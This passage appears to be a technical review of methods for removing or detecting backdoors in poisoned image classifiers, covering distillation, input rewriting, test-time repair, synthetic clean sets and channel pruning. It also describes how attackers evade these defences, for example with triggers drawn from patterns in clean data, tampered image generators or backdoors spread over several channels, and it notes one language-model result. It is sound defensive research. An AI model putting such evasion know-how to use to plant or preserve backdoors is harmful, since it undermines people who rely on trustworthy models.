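The lack of labels mainly affects accuracy on GTSRB. Most methods that trained on correct labels raised the model's accuracy by almost 2 points, whereas a student trained to match its teacher is unlikely to correct the teacher's mistakes.

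Doubling the number of images raised accuracy but also slightly raised the average ASR. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR rose from 9.9% to 16.7%. Pang and colleagues also tried smaller sets of 500 and 1,000 images, which mostly gave lower accuracy and a higher ASR.

Heavy poisoning weakens the method. The ASR after repair was 3.0% with a BadNets patch on 10% of the training images, but 19.3% with the patch on 20%. NAD and I-BAU, which use labels, both reduced it to 2% or less. Pang and colleagues suggest that so much poison biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student inherits this bias.

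### Images from another source

The student can learn from images that belong to none of the model's classes, because the teacher still assigns them class probabilities. Pang and colleagues repaired the CIFAR-10 models with three other sets of images.

| Images used | Number | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% (WaNet) |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 2,500 | 82.6% | 18.0% | 83.9% (WaNet) |
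| Tiny ImageNet | 2,500 | 91.1% | 15.3% | 61.8% (Blend) |
| ImageNet sample from 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 92.0% | 9.7% | 22.6% (WaNet) |

The defence sometimes failed almost completely, which the averages don't show. Using traffic sign images removed five of the six backdoors fairly well but left WaNet with an ASR of 83.9%. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the images came from more classes. The student's accuracy was 91.1% when it learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each Tiny ImageNet picture, but 88.8% when it learned only the teacher's top label, probably because objects such as teapots have no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes.

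Using more images from another source could also make removal less effective. The ASR of Blend, WaNet and SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern, rose as Pang and colleagues used more ImageNet pictures. They suspect that some internet pictures contain light noise similar to these triggers, which would mean that untampered images can activate a backdoor.

### Keeping the weights and changing the input

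*REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled images from the same source as the model's training data, but does not change the model's weights. It puts a trainable network in front of the model to rewrite each image, and shuffles the class names assigned to the model's outputs. If the model's "dog" output now means "ship", the front network has to turn a picture of a ship into something the model classifies as a dog. Such large changes also destroy the trigger. To train the front network, REFINE uses the suspect model's own predictions on clean images as labels.

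With REFINE, seven attacks on CIFAR-10 had an ASR below 2%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points. In a separate test without the shuffle, six of the seven attacks kept an ASR above 60%, because the front network could leave most of the image, including the trigger, unchanged.

On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was below 3%. Accuracy rose for only three attacks and fell by 4.5 points for one, although Chen and colleagues write that it improved. They also tested an attacker who trained the model against a simulated version of the defence. The ASR was still about 1%, probably because the defender's shuffle and front network differed from the attacker's. The backdoor remains in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the front network is still exposed.

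### Repairing a model from live inputs

Both of these methods need images without triggers. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, a 2024 conference paper by Guan, Liang and He, instead starts with 100 unlabelled live inputs, about ten of which contain the trigger. The defender has the model's weights but doesn't know which ones contain the trigger. The method, TTBD, uses the triggered inputs to find the backdoor.

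The method first gives each input in a batch a suspicion score. To score an input, it deletes neurons that respond strongly to that input but matter little for the batch overall, then counts how many predictions change across the batch. If the input contains a trigger, the deletions are likely to disable the backdoor, which changes the predictions for the other triggered inputs and for some clean ones. The method treats the six inputs with the highest scores as triggered.

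It then estimates what each neuron contributes, using the Shapley value from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

Here π is a random order for deleting the neurons, S is the set of neurons that come after neuron i in that order, and V measures how well the network does with only the neurons in brackets. The formula averages the difference neuron i makes over many orders. An exact calculation would take too long, so Guan and colleagues use about 40 orders.

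The method calculates two values for each neuron. For the first, V is the share of the six suspicious inputs that keep their original predicted label, which for a triggered input is normally the attacker's target. For the second, V is the same share over all 100 inputs. Most of these are clean, so this share stands in for clean accuracy. The method then deletes neurons with a high first value and a low second value, and does no retraining afterwards.

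The next table shows clean accuracy followed by ASR, averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-pruning and ANP used 5% of the training data as a clean set.

| Dataset and network | No repair | Fine-pruning | ANP | TTBD, own detector | TTBD, TeCo detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 92.3% / 88.2% | 92.5% / 66.1% | 87.8% / 12.7% | 89.7% / 2.3% | 89.4% / 1.6% |
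| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 89.9% / 85.4% | 89.9% / 83.1% | Cannot run | 87.6% / 2.6% | 87.5% / 65.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 54.3% / 99.0% | 50.9% / 87.0% | 50.3% / 46.1% | 50.1% / 2.1% | 51.0% / 2.1% |

Even 50 inputs, five of them triggered, reduced the average ASR on VGG19 to 2.6%. Accuracy falls more on Tiny ImageNet, where Guan and colleagues think the network has fewer spare neurons. They note that fine-tuning on some clean samples could recover the lost accuracy.

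### What detection errors cost

TeCo, the corruption-based detector, did no better than guessing on VGG19. When TeCo chose the suspicious inputs, five of the seven attacks on VGG19 kept an attack success rate above 80%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points, almost the same as in the successful repair with the other detector, so a defender could not have detected the failure from clean accuracy.

Choosing the suspicious inputs at random on PreAct-ResNet18 left an average ASR of 65.2% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. All the models in these comparisons had a backdoor. On a clean model, every input the method picked would be a false alarm, and the repair might lower accuracy by a similar amount for no benefit.

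The inputs the detector does not pick are not a clean set either. If ten of the 100 inputs contain the trigger and the detector picks six, at least four of the other 94, or more than 4%, contain the trigger. Guan and colleagues therefore advise against fine-tuning on the unpicked inputs.

An attacker can also use the trigger sparingly. Guan and colleagues tested a trigger rate of 1%, with some batches entirely clean. Combining 20 batches and using both detectors reduced the average ASR to 5.7%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%. Whatever the rate, the repair can begin only after the attacker has used the trigger, and some early attacks will probably have succeeded by then.

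### Streams of inputs and tasks

Repairing a model from live inputs gives outsiders some influence over its weights. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) studies this risk in models that keep adapting to their inputs. The attacker sends poisoned inputs but does not control their position in the input stream. For one adaptation method, accuracy recovered after enough ordinary inputs followed. An attacker might try something similar against a backdoor repair that runs continuously, although the models in this study were not removing backdoors.

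*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) points out that when a model learns new tasks over time, protecting what it has already learned can also protect an old backdoor, while aggressive updates can damage useful knowledge. Its method cleans the data for each new task as it arrives and trains separate expert networks, without needing images from earlier tasks.

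An operator can clean each input instead of changing the model. *SemPurify* (2026) notes that detection alone leaves the trigger in place, so the operator cannot use the flagged input. Its purifier extracts information about the image's content at several levels and uses it to guide the restoration. Many earlier purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and can be slow. *ODPure* takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, which may be fast enough for an offline audit but not for a moving car.

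They can also be unreliable. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, the diffusion-based purifier ZIP lowered accuracy by at least 9 points and left an ASR above 75% for three of seven attacks. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) works on the model's internal features while the model runs, partly to avoid the computation such purifiers require or the need to train one for each domain.

### Backdoors that survive clean distillation

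Distillation on clean data removes a backdoor only if nothing in that data activates it. This assumption holds well for ordinary triggers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored ImageNet models into smaller networks using only clean images. They then repeated this with backdoors tied to patterns that already occur in many ordinary images. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student.

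| Backdoor | ASR in the teacher | ASR in the student |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Blend: faint second image | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| WaNet: slight warp | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Refool: reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| Pattern found in clean data, first version | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| Pattern found in clean data, second version | 100% | 96.65% |

With another pair of networks, the two new backdoors had an ASR of 94.83% and 98.96% in the student. The paper's summary reports an ASR above 96%, which is true of three of these four results.

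Checking the distillation data more carefully would not solve this problem, because the images are unaltered. Using images from another source may not help either. When Lee and colleagues distilled with COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the student's ASR was 100% for both versions. It fell to zero when they used a 50-class subset of ImageNet with no images from the target class, but a defender does not know which class to leave out. The ASR may also have fallen only because the student never saw the target class and so did not learn to predict it.

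These students were new networks, but the student in Pang and colleagues' method keeps about four-fifths of the suspect model's weights, so it would probably be no safer. Lee and colleagues also applied five removal methods directly to the ResNet-50 models. Only one removed the first version of the backdoor, and none removed the second, which kept an ASR of at least 99.8%.

All of this evidence comes from vision models, in attacks where the attacker controlled the teacher's training. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models. Backdoors from earlier attacks mostly did not pass to the student, according to the paper because their triggers rarely occur in distillation data. Backdoors did pass when the attacker could anticipate the data, even if they knew only a dataset from an overlapping domain. A defender who distils on a well-known public dataset may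 therefore be easier to attack than one whose data is hard to predict.

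## Synthetic and borrowed data in place of a clean set

Most repair methods need labelled images from the same source as the suspect model's training data. A defender who has none can borrow similar images from a public dataset, generate new ones, or reconstruct them from the model. Repair with these substitutes often removes the backdoor, but the repaired model is usually less accurate than one repaired with real training images. If the suspect model labels the images or helps to generate them, the backdoor can pass into the repaired model.

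### How much accuracy borrowed images cost

Wei and colleagues compared five kinds of clean set on CIFAR-10:

- seen images, taken from the unpoisoned part of the training set (the researchers knew which images these were, but a real defender would not)
- reserved images, held out from the same source before training
- reserved-style images with altered brightness, a change that the model had not met in training
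- synthetic images from image generators
- external images, which are ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

Each set was 5% the size of the training data, so differences in the results come from the kind of image, not the number of images. The team trained models with seven attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, SIG, ISSBA, IAD and a low-frequency attack, whose trigger is a smooth pattern. They tested seven defences: plain fine-tuning; NAD; ANP; FT-SAM, which fine-tunes towards weights that tolerate small changes; FST, which pushes the network's features away from their backdoored state; SAU, which trains against misleading perturbations; and NPD, which adds a layer to filter the network's features.

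The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR for five of the defences against BadNets.

| Clean set | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU | ANP | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7% / 1.9% | 90.2% / 1.2% | 86.8% / 0.7% | 89.0% / 1.3% | 87.9% / 0.2% |
| Altered brightness | 88.2% / 1.6% | 89.7% / 1.6% | 87.6% / 1.7% | 86.9% / 0.3% | 87.6% / 0.4% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% / 3.2% | 87.8% / 0.8% | 88.5% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.5% | 87.3% / 1.0% |
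| External | 76.4% / 1.7% | 79.7% / 0.8% | 79.9% / 0.8% | 82.7% / 0.0% | 84.3% / 0.1% |

Every combination removed the backdoor, but using external images instead of reserved ones lowered accuracy by 12 points for fine-tuning, 6 for ANP and less than 4 for NPD. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences to how much of the network each method changes, since ANP and NPD leave most of the weights unchanged.

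Unfamiliar images produce larger errors than images from the source of the model's training data, so fine-tuning on them moves the weights further from their backdoored values. This can help break the link between the trigger and the target class, but it also overwrites features that the model needs for its ordinary task.

The results for other attacks fit this explanation. Seen images preserved the most accuracy with every defence, but fine-tuning on them removed Blend poorly, and unseen images worked better. But where seen images already removed a backdoor, switching to unseen ones sometimes raised the ASR and made it vary more between runs. A defender therefore can't rely on unseen images to make a repair more thorough. The accuracy lost by using them is also hard to notice, because measuring it requires labelled images from the original source.

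### Adjusting the images to suit the model

Wei and colleagues try to recover the lost accuracy by changing the borrowed images before the repair. Their method, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), keeps the suspect model f fixed and looks for small changes that make it more confident in each image's correct label:

$$\min_{g:\,\lVert g(x_i)-x_i\rVert_p \le \delta} \;\sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

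Here g is the adjustment, ℓ is the classification error, and δ limits how far an image may change. In the experiments, GIC adds a separate pattern to each image. It starts each pattern at zero and improves it over 100 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1. The defender then runs an ordinary repair method on the adjusted images.

GIC raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model from 76.4% to 85.1% with external images, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy. With reserved images, it added only 0.3 points. Against BadNets, the ASR changed by at most about 1.5 points for any of the six defences compared.

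GIC could in principle put the trigger into the clean set. Adding the trigger to an image from the target class would make the model more confident in the correct label, and training on such images would reinforce the backdoor. The size limit makes this harder, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images do not resemble poisoned ones.

They also prove a result for a classifier with two classes. If the model assigns an adjusted image and a training image the same probability p, the squared distance between their features is at most

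$$4M^2 - \frac{4}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\left(\log\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$$

where M is the greatest length a feature vector can have and W holds the weights of the final layer. The limit shrinks as the model becomes more confident. But it applies to any two inputs with the same probability, including a poisoned training image, so the theorem does not show that the adjusted images resemble clean ones.

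The method also works less well on harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images removed a BadNets backdoor but left the model with 15.4% clean accuracy, which GIC raised to 39.6%. Unrepaired models in Guan, Liang and He's Tiny ImageNet experiments averaged 54.3%, so even the improved model is probably too damaged to use. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, which leaves only 25 images per class in a 5% set. On GTSRB, FT-SAM with synthetic images reached 90.1% without GIC and 96.6% with it.

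### Why realistic reconstructions are not enough

Model inversion uses the suspect model to produce the images. In the simplest version, the defender chooses a class and changes the pixels of a random image until the model assigns it to that class. For models trained on colour photographs, this usually produces noise that the model classifies confidently but that has few features of the real class.

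Later methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The defender searches over z instead of individual pixels. This makes the result look natural because the generator rarely produces unnatural images.

In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen and colleagues gave I-BAU synthetic images in place of a clean set. One generator produced almost perfect traffic signs, but the average attack success rate after repair was more than ten times as high as with real images.

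If the model's predictions on the generated images are fragile, I-BAU's search finds a small meaningless pattern instead of something like the trigger, and trains the model against that pattern. The patterns it found had a size of 41.4 for real images, 35.7 for the near-perfect generated images, and 32.2 for images from GMI, an earlier GAN-based method.

Fine-tuning on generated images also changes the weights too much. After training, the model's error on its real training images is close to its minimum, so those images produce very small gradients (the values used to update each weight). Generated images often produce larger gradients, and accuracy drops quickly as the model adapts to these images.

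Their method, FRED, adds a loss for each problem:

$$L_{\text{input}} = -\cos\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\, f_\theta(G(z)+\delta)\big), \qquad L_{\text{weights}} = \big\lVert \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),\, y\big)\big\rVert_1$$

G(z) is the generated image, f_θ is the suspect model and y is the chosen class. The input loss is low when adding the pattern δ hardly changes the model's output. The weights loss is low when training on the image would barely change the model. FRED alternates between finding the δ that most changes the model's output on a batch of images and adjusting the images to reduce that change. It also keeps the images realistic and recognisable as class y.

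In tests on GTSRB, giving the input loss more weight reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 27% to 2%, but accuracy stayed between 72% and 82%. The weights loss alone kept accuracy at 94% or more but left an ASR of at least 37%. On a different trigger, a square called Trojan-SQ, using both losses gave 94.5% accuracy and a 5.9% ASR, compared with 86.5% and 10.1% for GMI.

### FRED compared with real images

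The table shows clean accuracy, then ASR, for GTSRB models after I-BAU repaired them using different sets of images. The real, GMI and FRED sets had 20 images per class. The borrowed set contained every image in a dataset of Chinese traffic signs, labelled with the suspect model's predictions.

| Attack and trigger | Real images | Borrowed signs | GMI | FRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0-inv: nearly invisible | 98% / 3% | 88% / 2% | 93% / 9% | 95% / 2% |
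| L2-inv: nearly invisible | 98% / 6% | 93% / 83% | 94% / 48% | 94% / 1% |
| Smooth: low-frequency pattern | 98% / 10% | 83% / 40% | 96% / 3% | 97% / 2% |
| WaNet: slight warp | 94% / 5% | 26% / 34% | 81% / 16% | 94% / 5% |
| IAD: different pattern for each input | 97% / 2% | 81% / 10% | 89% / 11% | 91% / 10% |
| Trojan-SQ: square | 96% / 1% | 40% / 6% | 86% / 10% | 94% / 6% |
| Trojan-WM: watermark | 96% / 1% | 47% / 30% | 84% / 30% | 87% / 9% |
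| Blend: faint second image | 96% / 8% | 47% / 51% | 82% / 48% | 92% / 22% |

FRED's synthetic images worked as well as real ones against WaNet. But FRED lost 9 points of accuracy against Trojan-WM and left an ASR of 22% against Blend, so the paper is generous in calling its performance mostly on par with real data. FRED still did far better than the borrowed signs, which it uses only to train its generator. It also avoided the failures of the pruning method by Zheng and colleagues, which didn't work against three of these eight attacks.

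The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 with 40 images per class. For L0-inv, accuracy was 76% with FRED and 89% with real images, although FRED had the lower ASR (6% versus 15%).

Better images can't fix a weakness in the repair method. On PubFig, a dataset of celebrity faces, the Blend attack still had a success rate of 44% after I-BAU repaired the model with real images, and 52% with FRED's images. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse left the Smooth attack's success rate at about 45% with either real images or FRED's.

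### One real image per class

When a few real images are available, FRED can add a loss that pulls the features of each generated image towards those of the real images in its class. Chen and colleagues tested this with one real image and 20 generated images per class, and ran I-BAU on the combined set.

| Dataset and attack | 20 real images per class | 1 real image | 1 real and 20 generated |
|---|---|---|---|
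| GTSRB, Smooth | 98% / 1% | 93% / 100% | 98% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, IAD | 82% / 3% | 52% / 18% | 85% / 1% |
| PubFig, Trojan-WM | 86% / 3% | 44% / 35% | 86% / 0% |

Repair with only one real image per class left the traffic-sign backdoor untouched and ruined the other two models. Adding the generated images made the repair at least as good as one with 20 real images. This is a strong result for a defender with very little data, but it covers only one attack per dataset. Differences of a few points may also be noise, because with 20 real images per class, the Smooth attack on GTSRB has an ASR of 1% in this table and 10% in the main comparison.

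Chen and colleagues also tried FRED's generated images in adversarial fine-tuning, which aims to make a model resist misleading inputs, not to remove a backdoor. On GTSRB, the generated images raised accuracy under PGD, a standard attack, from 9.0% to 22.8%, while the same number of real images raised it to 16.2%. On CIFAR-10, real images did much better, reaching 42.3% compared with 23.6% for generated ones. However, real images lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs by about 7 points, while generated ones lowered it by less than 2. The GTSRB result therefore doesn't show that generated images are generally better for training.

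### What the generator needs

FRED needs no images from the model's own source, but it does need a generator trained on related images. For the face model, Chen and colleagues trained one on a different set of celebrity faces. For CIFAR-10, they used STL-10, another set of everyday objects and animals. The defender has to know roughly what the model does and find a public dataset of the same type, which is easy for faces or traffic signs but may be impossible for a specialised industrial sensor.

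The categories do not have to match. The next table shows how the choice of generator data affected the repair of a CIFAR-10 model with an IAD backdoor.

| Generator's training data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 85% | 5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 89% | 2% |
| Caltech-256 | 80% | 24% |

Caltech-256 gave the worst result. Chen and colleagues suggest that its 30,609 images were too few to train the generator well. A defender who lacks 2,500 clean images from the right source may therefore need tens of thousands from a related one, though their labels need not match.

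### Distilling a poisoned teacher without data

Data-free distillation trains a student model to imitate the suspect model on generated images. Developers already use it to compress models whose training data is private. Distillation on clean images tends not to pass the backdoor to the student, so the data-free version might also produce a clean student without extra work.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether backdoors pass from teacher to student, using ten backdoored teachers on CIFAR-10. When the student learned from 10,000 real clean images, no backdoor passed to it. With three data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with an attack success rate above 90%.

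Two of these methods train an image generator alongside the student. The generator looks for images on which the teacher T and the student S disagree, while the student learns to agree:

$$\max_{G}\,\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\big]$$

This is efficient because the generator keeps producing images on which the student still differs from the teacher. But as the student learns the ordinary task, the response to the trigger becomes one of the largest remaining differences between them. The generator may then produce images that contain something like the trigger, and the student learns the teacher's response to it.

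The third method cuts patches from a single photograph instead of generating images, so the teacher has no influence on the images. Some backdoors still passed to the student. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's output probabilities can carry the backdoor even when the images contain no trigger. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that distillation on ordinary Tiny ImageNet pictures did not remove the Blend backdoor.

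Hong and colleagues' defence, ABD, addresses both routes. It copies the teacher and shuffles the channels in the copies' last few layers. This usually changes the prediction for a clean image, because recognising a real object takes many channels, but often not for a triggered one, because a backdoor relies on only a few. In one test, the size of the change separated clean from triggered images with an AUROC of 0.984. ABD trains the generator to avoid images whose prediction survives shuffling, or gives such images less weight when there is no generator. Later in training, it searches for small patterns that alter the student's outputs and trains the student to ignore them, much as I-BAU does.

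### Distillation with a built-in search for triggers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, also found that plain data-free distillation passes backdoors on, with an average ASR of about 50% and a maximum of 98% over many patch triggers. Their method trains a second generator to look for triggers while the student learns:

$$\min_S \max_{G,\,G_p}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S(x)-S(x+p)\rVert_1$$

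G makes an image x that increases the first term, the difference between teacher and student. G_p makes a small patch p that increases the second term, the change in the student's output when the patch is pasted at a random position. The student is trained to reduce both, so it copies the teacher except where a small patch would change its output. The weight λ was 0.1 in every experiment. Both generators start untrained, so unlike FRED, DHBE needs no related images.

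The table shows results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks with three patch sizes each. The last column covers only the three BadNets patches, pasted nine times into each image.

| Method | Clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR with nine patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 95.0% | 87.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.6% | 14.3% | 60.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 2,000 | 91.9% | 30.6% | 99.3% |
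| NAD | 2,000 | 90.6% | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| Neural Cleanse, told the target class | 1,000 | 93.4% | 19.7% | 72.1% |
| GDM, told the target class | 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.3% | 11.6% |
| DHBE | None | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

DHBE lost less than a percentage point of accuracy and did about as well as GDM, which reconstructs a range of possible triggers but needed 1,000 clean images and the identity of the target class.

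The last column matters for any repaired model because, if the repair only weakened the backdoor, an attacker could compensate by repeating the trigger. NAD reduced the ASR of a 3-by-3 patch to 7%, which would count as a success in many papers, but pasting the patch four times raised the ASR to 84%, and pasting it nine times raised it to 100%. With DHBE, the ASR never rose above 2% in this test.

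DHBE reduces accuracy more on harder tasks, with a drop of 2 to 4 points on Mini-ImageNet. A run takes about six hours on one graphics card, which is still modest compared with collecting a new dataset.

More seriously, Yan and colleagues evaluated DHBE only on patches, not on attacks like Blend and WaNet, against which the borrowed images worked least well. DHBE assumes that a trigger changes an image by much less than the difference between two classes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the changes to them are added up, a 5-by-5 patch can alter a colour image by at most 5 × 5 × 3 = 75. A watermark with 10% opacity over a whole CIFAR-10 image can alter it by up to 307, which is more than their estimate of 283 for the distance between cats and dogs. The patch generator could not produce such a trigger, and a student trained to ignore changes that large might also ignore real differences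 between classes.

DHBE has a privacy advantage over model inversion. FRED's images of one person in PubFig gradually came to resemble that person, which would be a problem if the training data were confidential. Yan and colleagues report that DHBE's generated images show no recognisable features of the training set.

### Whether generated images can carry a trigger

To check FRED's images for triggers, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised the trigger perfectly on held-out test images. It found no triggers in 100 generated images per class from GTSRB models with several different backdoors. They then adjusted the generator's input to bring each image as close as possible to a version with the trigger, and the classifier still found none. The generator had learned only from clean images and apparently could not produce the trigger.

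Chen and colleagues also poisoned the generator's training data with one nearly invisible trigger. No generated image contained the trigger at poisoning rates of 1% and 2%, but about 2% of images did at a rate of 50%. They treat this as low, but I-BAU failed with less contamination than that when Zeng and colleagues tested it on the same dataset. The result is reassuring only because a poisoning rate of 50% is unlikely.

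Their theoretical argument adds little to these tests. It shows that a generator able to produce backdoored images can't be in equilibrium with its discriminator, meaning a state in which neither could improve by changing alone. But real training only approaches equilibrium, and the theorem rules out such a generator only if the remaining room for improvement is less than

$$\frac{1-q'}{2}\left(\frac{1}{L\sqrt{2}}\right)^{p}\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)}$$

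where p is the number of random inputs to the generator, L limits how quickly the image changes with them, B is the input size beyond which images become meaningless, and q′ is a share between 0 and 1. With p = 100, L = 1 and B = 10, this is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No practical training run comes that close.

The result also depends on having a clean generator. Yan and colleagues distilled models on images reconstructed by other inversion methods, and the backdoors often passed to the students at rates similar to plain data-free distillation. Those students also learned from the teacher's outputs, whereas FRED pairs each image with a class the defender chose. Either the reconstructed images or the teacher's outputs could explain why the backdoors survived, and neither paper separates the two effects.

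An attacker might also tamper with the generation process itself. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained partly on images from a tampered process had an average ASR of 71.7% over six datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and that human inspectors did no better than chance at picking out the poisoned images. This is compatible with FRED's tests, which covered whether a backdoored classifier can put its trigger into images from an otherwise clean generator. A defender who downloads a generator to repair a downloaded classifier therefore has to trust a second supplier, and could add a new backdoor while removing the first.

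## Methods that use only the model's weights

A defender with no clean images or trusted generator can look for the backdoor in the model's weights. Removal methods change the weights so that the trigger stops working. Detection methods only estimate whether the model has a backdoor, which a platform needs to know before it distributes models that other people uploaded. Both kinds can run without clean samples, but their settings are hard to choose without data.

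### What channel Lipschitzness measures

A nine-pixel patch changes very little of an image, so if it changes the predicted class, some part of the network must amplify it strongly. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), by Zheng and colleagues, looks for channels that could amplify a small change this way and deletes them.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. Let F be the function from the input image to the output of one channel. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

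$$\lVert F(x) - F(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for every pair of images. CLP replaces the exact value with an upper bound that it can calculate from the weights. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most a factor σ(W), the matrix's spectral norm. Between layers, the network usually applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and never enlarges a difference. For channel k of layer l, the bound is therefore

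$$L_k^{(l)} \le \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where w_k holds the channel's own weights. All channels in a layer share the product over the earlier layers, so CLP needs only the first factor to compare them. In a convolutional layer, a channel's weights are a stack of small filters. CLP arranges them as a matrix and takes its spectral norm, an approximation that avoids building a far larger matrix.

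Batch normalisation changes a channel's sensitivity too. In a finished model, it divides the channel's output by a stored standard deviation r_k and multiplies it by a learned number γ_k. CLP treats the convolution and the normalisation as one layer, so the channel's score is

$$c_k = \frac{|\gamma_k|}{r_k}\,\sigma(W_k)$$

To check that high scores point to a backdoor, Zheng and colleagues ran the same images with and without a BadNets patch through a ResNet-18 and measured how much each channel changed. Most channels that reacted unusually strongly to the patch also had unusually high scores.

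### The pruning rule

CLP deletes a channel if

$$c_k > \mu + u\,s$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer, and u is the only setting. It does not retrain the model afterwards.

Take a layer with 64 channels, 63 of which have scores with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The remaining channel has filters with a spectral norm of 0.5, but batch normalisation divides its output by 0.5 and multiplies it by 3, so its score is 3.0. For the whole layer, the mean is 1.031 and the standard deviation is 0.318. With u = 3, the threshold is

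$$1.031 + 3 \times 0.318 \approx 1.98$$

and CLP deletes the outlier.

Outliers also raise the threshold, which is a problem when there are several. If seven of the 64 channels scored 3.0, the threshold would be 3.18 and CLP would delete none of them. Higher scores would not change this, because when m of K channels share the same high score, they can be at most √((K − m)/m) standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.85 for seven channels out of 64. CLP with u = 3 would therefore fail to remove a backdoor spread evenly over seven channels of such a layer.

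### CLP in its developers' tests and in others

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR from 97.5% to 1.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1 point. The other methods used 500 or 1,000 clean images, but none achieved an average ASR as low as CLP's on either dataset. CLP took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. The CIFAR-10 results for NAD and ANP are identical to two decimal places for three of the seven attacks, so at least one of those columns probably contains an error.

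CLP did much worse in later tests. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) each introduced a new method and compared it with CLP. Two of CLP's four developers worked on the first paper. Chen and colleagues also compared CLP with their own method, FRED. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by ASR, both measured after CLP.

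| Attack | Zheng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Iwahana and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Iwahana and colleagues, GTSRB | Chen and colleagues, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small patch | 93.5% / 1.4% | 91.3% / 33.1% | 90.1% / 77.5% | 93.7% / 93.0% | – |
| Blend: faint second image | 94.1% / 1.9% | 90.1% / 30.5% | 91.3% / 99.7% | 92.3% / 99.4% | 75% / 85% |
| WaNet: slight warp | 94.1% / 0.6% | 10.2% / 100% | 81.9% / 78.4% | 20.6% / 100% | 1% / 99% |
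| IAD: different pattern for each input | 92.8% / 9.9% | 90.2% / 7.4% | 90.3% / 2.2% | 92.8% / 7.9% | 92% / 10% |
| Smooth: low-frequency pattern | – | – | 92.8% / 99.2% | – | 18% / 2% |

Only IAD gave similar results across tests. With the low-frequency attack, the backdoor stayed intact in one test and the model was ruined in the other. On Tiny ImageNet, Iwahana and colleagues found that CLP kept the attack success rate below 10% for all six of their attacks, but for BadNets it lowered clean accuracy from 62% to 35%.

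### The assumption that breaks

Chen and colleagues attribute CLP's failures on Smooth, WaNet and Blend to the size of the triggers. CLP assumes that a backdoor channel has a large Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the channel's output can change relative to a change in the image. A trigger that changes the whole image needs less amplification, so the constant can be smaller. Suppose the backdoor has to change a channel's output by 6. If a patch changes the image by 2, the constant must be at least 3. If blending in a faint second image changes the image by 12, a constant of 0.5 is enough, and the channel may look like any other.

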